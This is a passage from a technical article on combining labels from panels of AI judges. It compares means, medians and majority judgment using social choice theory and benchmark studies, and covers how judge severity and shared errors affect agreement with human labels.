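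|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but 0–10 had the highest agreement on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5), and 0–100 had the highest on a test of sentence similarity. Each benchmark had 25 items, so these differences are weak grounds for choosing a scale. Li and colleagues also allowed fractions on every scale, so a judge could express a 7 out of 10 as 3.5 out of 5. The experiment therefore tests the range of numbers in the prompt, and doesn't show that a few whole-number levels work better than many.

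A judge's scores on the three scales would match after rescaling if the range made no difference. They nearly did on moral choices, where average agreement was 0.958, but agreement on MT-Bench was only 0.740. Random variation between runs probably explains some of the inconsistency. Still, an evaluator who has estimated thresholds on one scale should estimate them again before using another.

### Whether more data can repair a wrong scale

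Katoch and colleagues write that no amount of additional data can correct the error of treating ordinal scores as interval data. Whether this is right depends on the kind of data added.

If the severe judge from the worked example grades a candidate with ability 1 and the lenient judge grades one with ability 0.5, the better candidate averages 3.00 and the weaker one 3.74. Grading more items this way only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong order. The Rasch model can't correct this, because the judges have no candidate in common. Having both judges grade both candidates on a modest number of items would fix the comparison. If both judges graded everything, the plain mean would also give the right order.

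Errors from the top of the scale are harder to remove. In the earlier example, the candidate whose outputs were half excellent and half poor had the higher average quality but the lower mean label. If the same judges grade both candidates, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their mean labels, so it still places the candidate with the higher average quality second, however many items there are.

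Liddell and Kruschke warn that no analysis that treats the labels as plain numbers can reliably detect the problem. The ordered-probit models they recommend can estimate a separate spread for each candidate, but they assume that quality is normally distributed. That assumption fails here because the quality of the half-excellent, half-poor outputs has two peaks. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) reports that, in surveys of well-being, ordered-response models have problems similar to those of plain averages when researchers compare means. A scale with more levels at the top would address the cause directly if judges used the extra levels.

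Human labels can correct part of the error, and a few labels provide most of the improvement. Without calibration, the typical error of Sunkavalli's judges was 191 points out of 1000. Correcting each judge's average with ten human-scored essays lowered it to 167, and using a hundred lowered it only to 160, because judges also disagree with people about particular essays. Grading each essay repeatedly made a judge's scores more stable but didn't reduce its bias. At a pass mark of 600, the uncalibrated judge Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by their human scores. Calibrating with a hundred essays lowered that share to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%.

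## What social choice theory says about the rules

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's votes or judgments into one decision. Most of its theorems concern only the rule for combining votes, so they also hold when the votes are labels from a panel of AI judges.

Unlike citizens, who vote for what they want, AI judges report how good an output is. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, insist on this difference even for human juries, because a wine judge may dislike a wine and still give it a high grade for its merits. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, study groups whose judgments can be right or wrong, and mention AI agents as a possible application. AI judges also have no right to an equal vote, so an evaluator with good evidence that one judge is more accurate may give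 it more weight.

Judges with equal votes can have unequal influence. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) applies to AI judges the Banzhaf power index, which measures how often one voter's ballot determines the outcome. With three pass-or-fail votes, a judge's vote is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time if all combinations of votes are equally likely. In the Office Comprehension Benchmark, GPT-5.4's vote was decisive about twice as often as Gemini's.

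### May's theorem for two labels

In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets a short list of conditions. *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) gives a short proof that also applies to the labels "pass" and "fail".

The rule must return pass, fail or a tie for every combination of labels, including combinations in which some judges give no label. The verdict must not depend on which judge gave which label. If every pass becomes a fail and every fail a pass, the verdict must switch too. If the verdict is a pass or a tie and one judge moves towards pass, the verdict must be a pass.

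If equally many judges say pass and fail, the verdict must be a tie. A pass verdict would become a fail if every label were switched, even though the counts would stay the same. If passes outnumber fails, removing the surplus passes gives a tie. Restoring one of them turns the tie into a pass, and the verdict stays a pass as the rest are restored.

TruLens and Vally meet these conditions on binary labels, because when one judge returns nothing usable, the remaining judges decide the result. Inspect's default doesn't, because it leaves an item with one pass and two missing labels unscored, whereas May's last condition requires a pass. Leaving the item unscored is still reasonable, since a single label is weak evidence.

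The condition that a rule treat pass and fail alike is open to the same objection as Marichal and Mesiar's condition on reversing the scale. An evaluator who considers wrongly passing an item much worse than wrongly failing one may prefer to pass an item only when every judge passes it.

### Three outputs and Arrow's theorem

May's theorem also covers pairwise verdicts, in which each judge picks the better of two outputs. With three outputs, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose that, from best to worst, judge A ranks them X, Y, Z, judge B ranks them Y, Z, X, and judge C ranks them Z, X, Y. Then two of the three judges prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

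Pairwise votes also ignore how much better one output is than the other. Suppose judges A, B and C give output X the labels 3, 4 and 1, and give output Y the labels 2, 3 and 5. Two judges prefer X, so X wins the vote. But X's sorted labels are (1,3,4) and Y's are (2,3,5), so Y does at least as well in every position. In 2017, Balinski and Laraki named this the domination paradox. In a poll before the 2012 French presidential election, François Hollande's grades dominated Nicolas Sarkozy's. Balinski and Laraki showed that the same grades could come from ballots on which Sarkozy beats Hollande by 59.57% to 26.19%.

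The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble with rankings is general. With three or more candidates, no rule that combines every possible set of rankings into one ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- If every judge ranks X above Y, the final ranking has X above Y.
- No single judge determines the final ranking regardless of the others.
- The final order of X and Y depends only on how the judges rank those two against each other.

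Averaging ranks violates the last condition. In one of Condorcet's examples, 81 judges rank candidates P, Q and R, and each judge gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. P gets 109 points, Q gets 101 and R gets 33. But if R drops out, Q beats P by 41 votes to 40.

Grades on a shared scale avoid this problem. An output's mean or median depends only on its own labels, so removing another output can't change it, provided that judges grade each output separately. If they see the outputs together, a different set might change their labels. Ranking by mean or median also can't produce a cycle, because the means or medians are already in order. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because, besides using each judge's ranking, the rule compares one judge's 4 with another judge's 3.

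If judges mean different things by the same labels, the problem returns. Suppose the labels are as follows.

| Output | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If only the order of each judge's labels is meaningful, the evaluator may replace one judge's 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 4 and 5. Y comes first, with a median of 3, if the judge is A, Z comes first if it is B, and X comes first if it is C. Balinski and Laraki conclude that a group can't make consistent decisions without a common language of grades, which is similar to Marichal and Mesiar's theorem on separate ordinal scales.

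AI judges often order items similarly even when they differ in severity, which should make majority cycles uncommon. Agreement on order doesn't make their labels comparable, though. An evaluator who converts the labels to ranks removes the differences in severity, but then has to give up one of Arrow's conditions.

### Why exaggeration moves a mean but not a median

Arrow's theorem does not rule out the mean, the median or many other rules for shared grades, so an evaluator needs another reason to choose between them, such as resistance to exaggeration. Suppose the labels (2,4,5) from the running example are the honest opinions of three human experts, and each wants the verdict to be as close as possible to their own opinion.

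| What the experts report | Labels | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | (2,4,5) | 3.67 | 4 |
| A reports 1 instead of 2 | (1,4,5) | 3.33 | 4 |
| B reports 5 instead of 4 | (2,5,5) | 4 | 5 |

Under the mean, both exaggerations work, and B gets exactly the verdict B wanted. Under the median, A's exaggeration has no effect, and B's makes the verdict worse from B's point of view. An expert whose opinion is below the median can change the median only by reporting something above it, which moves the median further from the expert's opinion. The same holds in reverse for an expert above the median, and an expert whose opinion equals the median has nothing to gain.

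The argument works for any expert with single-peaked preferences, meaning that the expert has one favourite level and, on either side of it, always prefers a nearer level to a more distant one. In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin characterised the rules that resist misreporting in this setting. As *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes, all such rules that treat voters alike and can produce every level take the median of the real votes and some fixed "phantom" votes. With three judges and two phantoms, different choices of phantoms give quite different rules.

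| Phantom votes | (2,2,5) | (2,4,5) | (1,3,5) | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Lowest label |
| 1 and 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Median |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Highest label |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3, unless all labels are above it or all below |
| 2.33 and 3.67 | 2.33 | 3.67 | 3 | Evenly spaced phantoms |

The last rule is a compromise between the median and the mean. If every label is either the lowest or the highest on the scale, it returns their mean, so (1,1,5) gives 2.33. Jennings and colleagues prove that no other rule both has this property and resists misreporting. Its weakness, which the mean shares, is that it assumes the levels are equally spaced, because it places the phantoms at equal distances.

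Balinski and Laraki also require the verdict to rise if every judge raises their label. This excludes phantoms in the middle of the scale and leaves only the order statistics, such as the lowest label and the median. They count opportunities for manipulation by adding the number of judges who can raise the verdict to the number who can lower it. With three judges, this total is at most six for the mean and four for any order statistic.

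Some graders might report a range instead of a single label. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, proves that with an odd number of voters, only one rule treats voters alike, resists misreporting and never picks a range when everyone would prefer another. That rule takes the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends, so the ranges 2–3, 3–5 and 4–4 would give 3–4. With an even number of voters, no rule has all three properties.

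Deliberate exaggeration isn't the main concern with an AI judge that grades alone, because it doesn't see the other labels. But the median also limits the effect of a severe judge or a misread output, for the same reason it limits the effect of exaggeration.

This protection is weaker when the aim is to influence a ranking. Suppose X has the labels (2,4,5) and Y has (3,3,3). If B wants Y to win, B can give X a 2 instead of a 4, which lowers X's median from 4 to 2, below Y's median of 3. Balinski and Laraki prove that no grading rule of the kind they study prevents this completely. With order statistics, however, a judge who prefers the losing output can't both raise its verdict and lower the winner's. The problem is most serious when a judge is related to a candidate, and special rules exist for contestants who judge each other (see "When a judge has a stake in the result" below).

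### How majority judgment separates equal medians

Medians produce many ties. Majority Judgment, which Balinski and Laraki introduced for both juries and elections, ranks candidates by their median grade. If two candidates have the same median, it breaks the tie by removing one copy of that grade from each candidate's list and comparing the medians of what remains, repeating this until they differ. Only candidates with identical sets of grades remain tied.

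*Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* gives an example with the grades 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The median is 6, and removing it leaves four grades with a lower median of 5. Repeating this step gives the sequence 6, 5, 7, 2, 9. With three judges, the procedure compares the median first, then the lowest label, then the highest. The labels (3,4,4) therefore beat (2,4,5), although both have a mean of 3.67.

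For even panels, Balinski and Laraki choose the lower median because it rewards agreement. The labels (3,3,3,3) beat (2,2,4,5) by 3 to 2 under the lower median, but lose by 3 to 4 under the upper median. Agreement also decided a ranking when six academics at Université Paris-Dauphine graded applicants for doctoral fellowships in 2015. One applicant had one Excellent, four Very Goods and one Good. Another had two Excellents, two Very Goods, a Good and a Passable. Both had a median of Very Good, but the first applicant ranked higher because their grades were closer together. A pairwise vote would have favoured the second applicant by 3.5 to 2.5, counting a tie as half a vote each.

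Whether agreement deserves a reward is debatable for AI judges. It may indicate clear quality, or only that the models share a blind spot.

With thousands of labels, a shortcut gives almost the same ranking. For two candidates with the same median, the evaluator calculates the share of each one's labels above the median and the share below it. The candidate with the largest of these four shares ranks higher if that share is above the median and lower if it is below. In the 2012 French poll, Hollande and François Bayrou both had a median of Good.

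| Candidate | Grades above Good | Grades below Good |
|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 45.05% | 43.28% |
| Bayrou | 34.06% | 40.71% |

The largest share is 45.05%, so Hollande ranks higher. But if 2% of all Hollande's grades had been Good instead of something better, the largest share would have been 43.28% and Bayrou would have ranked higher, even with far fewer grades above Good than Hollande. The tiebreak can be sensitive to small changes when a candidate's grades are almost evenly divided around the median.

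Ties are likely if judges use only part of the scale. In a 2006 wine competition near Bordeaux, juries of about five judges graded 1,247 wines on a five-level scale, and 97% of the grades fell on three levels. A preliminary evaluation recommended more levels.

### What ranking by medians can cost

*The Majority Judgement voting procedure* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2008) is among the early criticisms of Majority Judgment. One problem with the rule arises when an evaluator pools the labels of separate panels.

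| Labels | X | Y | Median of X | Median of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | (1,2,2) | (1,1,5) | 2 | 1 |
| Panel 2 | (4,4,4) | (3,3,5) | 4 | 3 |
| Both panels, lower median | (1,2,2,4,4,4) | (1,1,3,3,5,5) | 2 | 3 |

X wins on both panels, yet Y wins when the evaluator pools the labels. This can also happen with an odd number of labels. If a third panel gives the same labels as panel 1, X wins on all three panels, but the ordinary median of the nine labels is 2 for X and 3 for Y.

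This can't happen with the mean if each panel gives both outputs the same number of labels. If X has the higher mean on each panel, it also has the higher total on each, so its pooled total and pooled mean are higher too. In the example, Y has the higher mean on panel 1 (2.33 to 1.67), so X doesn't lead on both panels.

The median is consistent in a more limited sense. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) considers a regulator who surveys two towns. If a candidate gets the same grade in both, it seems natural that a single survey of both towns should also give that grade. The lower median always meets this requirement. If it is 3 in each town, then more than half of each town's labels are at least 3 and at least half are at most 3, so the same is true of the pooled labels. However, pooling may not preserve the order of two candidates, even when both towns agree on it.

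A benchmark that takes the median of labels pooled over languages or subjects could therefore rank a candidate first in every category and second overall. Taking the median only within each item and then averaging the verdicts avoids this reversal, but the score then depends on the spacing of the levels again.

Under the lower median, leaving out a judge who prefers an item can also make that item win. Suppose judges A, B and C give X the labels 5, 2 and 2, and give Y the labels 4, 1 and 3. Y wins with a median of 3 to X's 2, although A and B both prefer X. Without A, the lower medians are 2 for X and 1 for Y, so X wins.

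Voting theorists call this the no-show paradox, because a voter can get a better result by not voting. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* illustrates it with 21 pupils choosing a school outing. All but one prefer a high ropes course to the zoo, but the zoo gets the higher median grade. If one of the keenest pupils had been absent, the ropes course would have won. The paradox can't occur under Majority Judgment with only three grades, or under the mean. An AI judge has no reason to abstain, but its label may be missing because of a technical error or a rule that excludes it from grading related models.

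### When the parts of a rubric contradict the whole

Panels often grade several criteria, which raises a different problem. Suppose an output passes only if it is both accurate and complete.

| Judge | Accurate? | Complete? | Pass overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The output passes if the judges vote on each criterion, but fails if they vote on the overall result. Each judge's verdicts are consistent, but the three majority verdicts taken together are not. Using the median doesn't help, because the median of binary labels is the majority label.

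Dietrich and List show that the same conflict arises with numbers. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Multiplying the mean estimates doesn't give the mean estimate of GDP either. But for a rubric that only adds up points, the mean is always consistent, because the mean of the totals equals the total of the means. The median can still be inconsistent, which is why the median of the judges' shares in *DLawBench* can differ from the result of voting on each criterion.

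Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions are linked in this way, no rule can do all of the following: accept every consistent set of judgments, always return consistent verdicts, treat all judges alike, treat competing positions alike, settle each question independently of the others, and keep a verdict whenever another judge comes to agree with it. They suggest giving up the requirement to settle questions independently. The panel can then vote on the criteria and derive the overall result from those verdicts, and the output in the example passes.

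When a rubric requires an output to meet every criterion, a majority vote on each criterion is never stricter than a majority vote on the overall result. With two criteria, if most judges think the output meets both, then most must think it meets each one. To see how much the choice can matter, suppose each of three judges is right about each criterion 80% of the time and their errors are independent.

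| What the output really meets | Passes by votes on criteria | Passes by vote on the overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 80% | 70% |
| One criterion | 9% | 7% |
| Neither | 1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the criteria passes more of the good outputs and slightly more of the bad ones, so it seems the better default unless wrong passes are especially harmful. These figures would change if judges made the same mistakes. Shared mistakes also limit Condorcet's jury theorem on the accuracy of large panels (see "When judges make the same mistakes" below).

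Deriving the overall result from the criteria does make it possible again to manipulate the result by misreporting. If B were a person who wanted the output to fail, B could falsely report that it is inaccurate. The panel would then vote two to one that the output is inaccurate, and it would fail.

The conflict can't arise if the judges differ only in severity, that is, if one of any two judges is at least as strict as the other on every criterion. Dietrich and List point out that the same judge is then in the middle on every question, so the panel's verdicts match that judge's and are consistent. In the table, B and C break this pattern because each is stricter on a different criterion. The Office Comprehension Benchmark comes close to this pattern, since GPT-5.4 alone nearly reproduces the panel's verdicts. Evaluators who store each judge's labels for every criterion can check how often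 the two ways of voting disagree before choosing one.

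## Which rule agrees best with human labels

Which rule agrees best with human labels depends on the kind of errors the judges make. If every judge gives the right label plus a small random error, the mean makes the best use of their labels. With three judges whose errors are independent and normally distributed, the median's root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) is 16% larger than the mean's. But if a judge sometimes gives a label that is far off, the median is safer, because it limits the effect of one extreme label.

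### Injected failures

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) tested this trade-off on three datasets, using 13 judges with 4 to 675 billion parameters. In HelpSteer 2, people rated 1,000 chatbot replies from 0 to 4 on five qualities. In a sample of 100 items from HelpSteer 3, people compared two replies. The third dataset, UltraFeedback, has reference labels from GPT-4, so it measures agreement with another AI judge rather than with people.

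Acharya and colleagues formed panels of three judges and replaced up to 50% of the judges' scores with bad ones of four kinds.

| Injected scores | What they imitate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every quality | Output that the program can't read | RMSE of mean and median within 0.3 of each other |
| The right scores, reversed | A judge that gets everything backwards | RMSE of mean and median within 0.3 of each other |
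| Lowest or highest score at random for each quality | A judge that confuses the qualities | Geometric median ahead at every rate from 10% |
| Random numbers, mostly far off the scale | A judge that invents scores | Mean's RMSE up to 540 times larger |

The third kind gives the most useful comparison. With 30% of the scores replaced, a panel of small judges had an RMSE of 1.45 on HelpSteer 2 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median (explained in the next subsection). The largest judge, Mistral Large 3, had an RMSE of 1.55 on its own. But 30% of its scores were replaced too, with no other judge to make up for them, so its RMSE is weak evidence of how well it does when it works normally.

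Without injected failures, the mean did best. The geometric median's RMSE was typically 0.9% higher, and never more than 6.4% higher. Both figures are well below the theoretical 16%, probably because the judges share many of their errors, which no form of averaging removes. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all three judges, the theoretical disadvantage falls to 4%. The mean also did slightly better when Acharya and colleagues injected correct scores with moderate random noise added.

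### The geometric median

The ordinary median of several labels has the smallest total distance to them. When judges rate several qualities, each judge's scores form a point in a space with one dimension per quality. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the judges' points.

Suppose an output deserves 2.5 for accuracy and 2.5 for style on a 0–5 scale. Two judges give (2,2) and (3,3), and a third, broken judge gives (0,5).

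| Rule | Verdict | Distance from the right scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.67, 3.33) | 1.18 |
| Median of each quality separately | (2, 3) | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | (2.21, 2.79) | 0.41 |

Every judge has equal influence on the geometric median, however far away its point is, so the broken judge can't move the verdict far. To find the geometric median, a program starts at the mean and weights each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate. It then takes the weighted mean as the new estimate and repeats the weighting and averaging until the estimate stops moving.

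Unlike the ordinary median, the method uses straight-line distance, which treats the steps of the scale as equal and a step in accuracy as equal to a step in style. When judges give a single label per item, the method is the same as the ordinary median and has no advantage. In the experiments, taking the median of each quality separately did about as well, except with the scores that were randomly lowest or highest.

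### Whether the mean's error is unbounded

Acharya and colleagues prove that if judges fail at all, the mean's error has no upper limit, however large the panel. Write y for the right label, αᵢ for the share of items on which judge i fails, and mᵢ for its average label when it fails. If the judges are right on average the rest of the time, the mean of N judges is off on average by

(1/N) Σ αᵢ (mᵢ − y).

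The proof makes this arbitrarily large by moving mᵢ further from y. On a scale from 1 to 5, however, mᵢ can be at most four levels from y. If every judge fails on 10% of items and the right label is 4, the mean is at most 0.3 levels too low on average. *ROPOLL* itself defines scores as lying between 0 and a maximum, and notes in an appendix that the program reading the judges' output guarantees this range. The theorem is correct for unbounded numbers, but it doesn't apply to ordinal labels.

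The largest gap in the experiments has the same cause. HelpSteer 2 uses a 0–4 scale, and for a reply with a true score of 2, about 94% of the "invented" scores would fall outside it. In the most extreme case, even the geometric median had an RMSE of about 9.2, more than twice the length of the scale. Rejecting out-of-range scores would have removed most of the problem under either rule.

Adding judges doesn't reduce this average error on a bounded scale either, so that part of the argument does hold. To compare the rules, suppose the right label is 4 and each of three judges returns 4 unless it fails, in which case it returns 1. If the failures are independent, the errors are as follows.

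| Failure rate | Average error, mean | Average error, median | RMSE, mean | RMSE, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.20 | 1.39 |

The median has the smaller average error as long as judges fail less than half the time, but it has the smaller RMSE only if they fail on less than one item in six. The median is either exactly right or three levels off, and RMSE squares the errors, which gives the large ones more weight. This probably explains why the rules performed so similarly when the injected scores were zeros. Zero is the bottom of the HelpSteer 2 scale, so the explanation Acharya and colleagues suggest, that injected scores near the middle of the scale leave the mean unchanged, does not apply there.

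Real failures of this kind were rare. On average, the program couldn't read 0.59% of the 13 judges' outputs on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3. The paper reports a 33% rate on HelpSteer 3 for its smallest judge, Gemma-4B. However, the paper's chart of the 13 judges goes no higher than 16%, and the 33% comes from a larger group that includes three Claude models, so it is unclear which judge failed that often.

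The program entered the zeros in these cases when it found no usable score. An evaluator can leave such labels out instead, as TruLens and Vally do. The median is more useful against failures that look like ordinary labels, such as a 5 from a judge that gives everything a 5.

### Panels against the best single judge

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested panels on the judges' own mistakes instead of injected ones. It used 5,003 human-labeled judgments from seven public benchmarks, divided into nine datasets, two with binary labels and seven with mostly ordinal labels of three to five levels. The judges were three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted label and writes no text.

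The table compares three panels with the most accurate of the four judges on each dataset. One panel takes the median of the three language models. The other two use all four judges, one taking the lower median and the other the upper median. Differences are in percentage points of exact agreement with the human reference labels.

| Dataset | Best judge | Median of three | Lower median of four | Upper median of four |
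|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 81.0% | −2.8 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| Health advice | 79.6% | −2.2 | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| Learner essays | 29.9% | −12.8 | −17.7 | −10.8 |
| Single chatbot turns | 65.3% | −0.2 | −2.7 | +0.8 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 60.5% | −3.1 | −8.8 | 0.0 |
| Assistant replies | 54.4% | −8.0 | −9.5 | −0.6 |
| Answers to lay questions | 71.5% | −2.0 | −2.8 | −0.6 |
| Dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) | 70.9% | 0.0 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
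| Dialogue replies (PersonaChat) | 74.6% | −0.7 | −1.3 | +1.0 |

No panel was significantly more accurate than the best judge on any dataset. The median of three was significantly less accurate than the best judge on the chemistry answers, the essays and the assistant replies. There was also no median panel that significantly beat the best judge when the judges graded a whole rubric at once, when they reasoned for longer, or when each maker's more expensive model replaced the cheaper one.

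Comparing a panel with the best single judge favors the judge, because an evaluator without human labels doesn't know which judge is best. On the five datasets where the published figures allow a comparison, the accuracy of the median of three judges was between 2.5 points below and 1.9 points above its members' average accuracy. A panel therefore mainly protects against an unlucky choice of judge. On the assistant replies, for example, Luna alone was right 39% of the time, the panel 46% and Gemini 55%.

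An evaluator who has human labels can use them to choose or train a single judge instead of using a panel. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, combined eight judges by plurality and counted ties as "no preference". The panel predicted people's preferences less accurately than one small model trained on such preferences.

### Confident errors that the other judges repeat

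A panel can correct a judge's mistake only if other judges get that item right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven ordinal datasets, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

Judges that all grade low would often agree on a wrong label by chance. The study therefore calculated how often each model gave the same wrong label on other items with the same criterion and human label. At that rate, only 50.3% of the verdicts should have repeated Jev's errors. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated its errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

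The median of the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 items. The choice of rule hardly matters in such cases, because mean, median and majority all return the same label when all the judges agree. Across all ordinal items, not just the confident errors, all four judges were wrong on 64.0% of the essay labels and on 17.2% to 31.5% of the labels in the other datasets. Any rule that returns one of the judges' labels must also be wrong on those labels.

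Some of these errors may come from faulty human labels. The raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had several ratings. That explanation doesn't work for health advice, where the physicians were unanimous on 11 of 12 confident errors and the language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts. Shared mistakes also limit how much extra judges can help (see "When judges make the same mistakes" below).

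### When judges grade too low

On 7.4% to 22.9% of the items, depending on the dataset, the four judges split evenly, so the median could be either of two labels. The upper median was more accurate than the lower one on eight of the nine datasets, by as much as 8.9 points on the assistant replies. The choice between them, which many evaluators would leave to their software, thus mattered more than most of the differences between the panels and the best judge.

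The study's reference labels could have favored the upper median, because the study averaged the raters' labels and rounded to the nearest level, with halves going up. If two raters give a 2 and a 3, the reference label is 3, which is also their upper median. Each essay had two raters, and 46.8% of the essay averages fell halfway between two levels, so rounding raised the essay labels by 0.23 levels on average.

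But rounding can't explain the result elsewhere. The average of three raters' labels never falls halfway between two levels, and the other datasets for which the study counted such averages had at most two each. A better explanation is that the judges graded too low. On six of the seven ordinal datasets, all four judges gave lower labels on average than people did, so resolving even splits upwards corrected part of the error. The exception was Topical-Chat, which is also the only dataset where the lower median did better. Even on the essays, the judges graded 0.54 to 1.04 levels below the raters' unrounded average.

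Correcting a judge's severity can change accuracy much more than choosing a median. Adding one level to all of Gemini's essay labels would have raised its exact accuracy from 29.8% to 59.6%. However, an evaluator needs human labels to know which correction to make. Topical-Chat and PersonaChat use the same wording for their criterion of how engaging a reply is, but adding one level raised the four judges' accuracy on PersonaChat from at most 27% to at least 69% and lowered it on Topical-Chat.

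Using the rounded mean of human labels as the reference can also favor one rule over another. If three people label an output 1, 1 and 3, the reference is 2, although their median is 1. A panel of judges with the same three labels would match that reference under a rounded mean but not under the median. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* didn't test a mean, so this doesn't affect its results, but anyone who reuses its published verdicts to compare the mean with the median should also try the raters' median as the reference.

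### When judges are too lenient

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied judges with the opposite fault. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high schools, and each model then judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. The judges recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

A majority vote makes this worse. Suppose each judge flags 25% of bad outputs and 4% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

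| Rule | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 25% | 4% |
| At least 8 of 14 judges flag the output | 1% | Almost none |
| At least 4 of 14 judges flag the output | 48% | 0.2% |

When most judges miss most errors, eight of them will hardly ever flag the same output. Four flags are still strong evidence of an error, because good outputs rarely get that many. Jain and colleagues use the term "minority veto" for the rule that rejects an output with four flags.

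The project measured success by the largest error, across models, in the estimated share of valid feedback. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project's page at the National University of Singapore, gives this error as 17.6% before voting, 14.8% with a majority vote and 2.8% with the veto. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs were malformed or missing, which affected the majority vote much more than the veto.

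The threshold of four suits these 14 judges and this task. A panel whose judges are stricter or share more errors would need a different threshold. An estimated share can also be nearly right despite individual mistakes, because missed errors and wrongly rejected outputs can cancel out. In the table, the veto still misses half of the bad outputs.

With some human labels, an evaluator can correct the estimated share of good outputs without a veto. If 90% of a model's outputs are good, and a judge passes 96% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones, it will pass 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 75% = 93.9% of all outputs. An evaluator who knows the judge's two rates can work backwards from 93.9% to 90%. The rates must be accurate, because a 10-point change in the true share of good outputs moves the pass rate by only 2.1 points. Jain and colleagues estimated the rates of all their judges from hand-labeled feedback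 from five models, which took about 200 hours of human work, and reduced the largest error to 1.2%.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a similar result on a much smaller scale. All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians who graded the same 50 items. A rule that passed an answer only if all four judges approved it agreed better with the clinicians than a majority vote that passed 2–2 splits. The study compared eight rules on those 50 items and presents the result as a hypothesis.

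A veto by 4 of 14 judges is the same as taking the fourth-lowest label, so it also works on ordinal scales. Like the median, it is an order statistic, so renumbering the levels doesn't change which label it picks. In the evidence on severe and lenient judges, a position above the middle of the sorted labels agrees better with people when judges grade too low, and a position below the middle does when they grade too high. The median is a sensible choice when the direction of the error is unknown, but a few human labels may be enough to determine it.

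### The mean of a single judge's distribution

A result from single judges also seems to support the mean. Before a language model writes a label, it computes a probability for every possible label, and evaluators normally use only the most likely label. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares this method with taking the mean of the distribution. In one example, 5 is the most likely score for both of two replies, but the means are 3.84 and 3.31, so only the mean separates them.

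They tested four judges on two benchmarks in which people had chosen the better of two replies. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark, RewardBench, when it scored each reply separately without writing out any reasoning.

| Method | Scale of 1–9 | Scale of 1–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| Median | 84.6% | 85.2% |
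| Rounded mean | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 86.7% |

Ties explain most of the mean's lead. A tie counted as half a correct answer, and on the 1–9 scale the most likely scores tied in 17% of the pairs. The mean picked the right reply in 72% of those pairs, which accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 of the 4 percentage points between the two methods. Rounding the mean brings most of the ties back. On the longer scale, where rounding causes few ties, the rounded mean did almost as well as the unrounded one.

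This result may not transfer to panels. One judge's distribution reflects that judge's own uncertainty, and the whole distribution shifts if the judge misunderstands the criterion. Judges on a panel differ in severity and make different kinds of errors, and the median helps with these differences. The experiment also tested whether a method picks the better of two replies, not whether it gives the same label as a person.

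The part about ties probably does transfer. Three labels on a 1–5 scale can have 13 different means but only five medians, so the mean will leave fewer pairs of outputs tied. This matters more when an evaluator is choosing between two outputs than when they are averaging verdicts over hundreds of items.

### How the measure and the reference label affect the result

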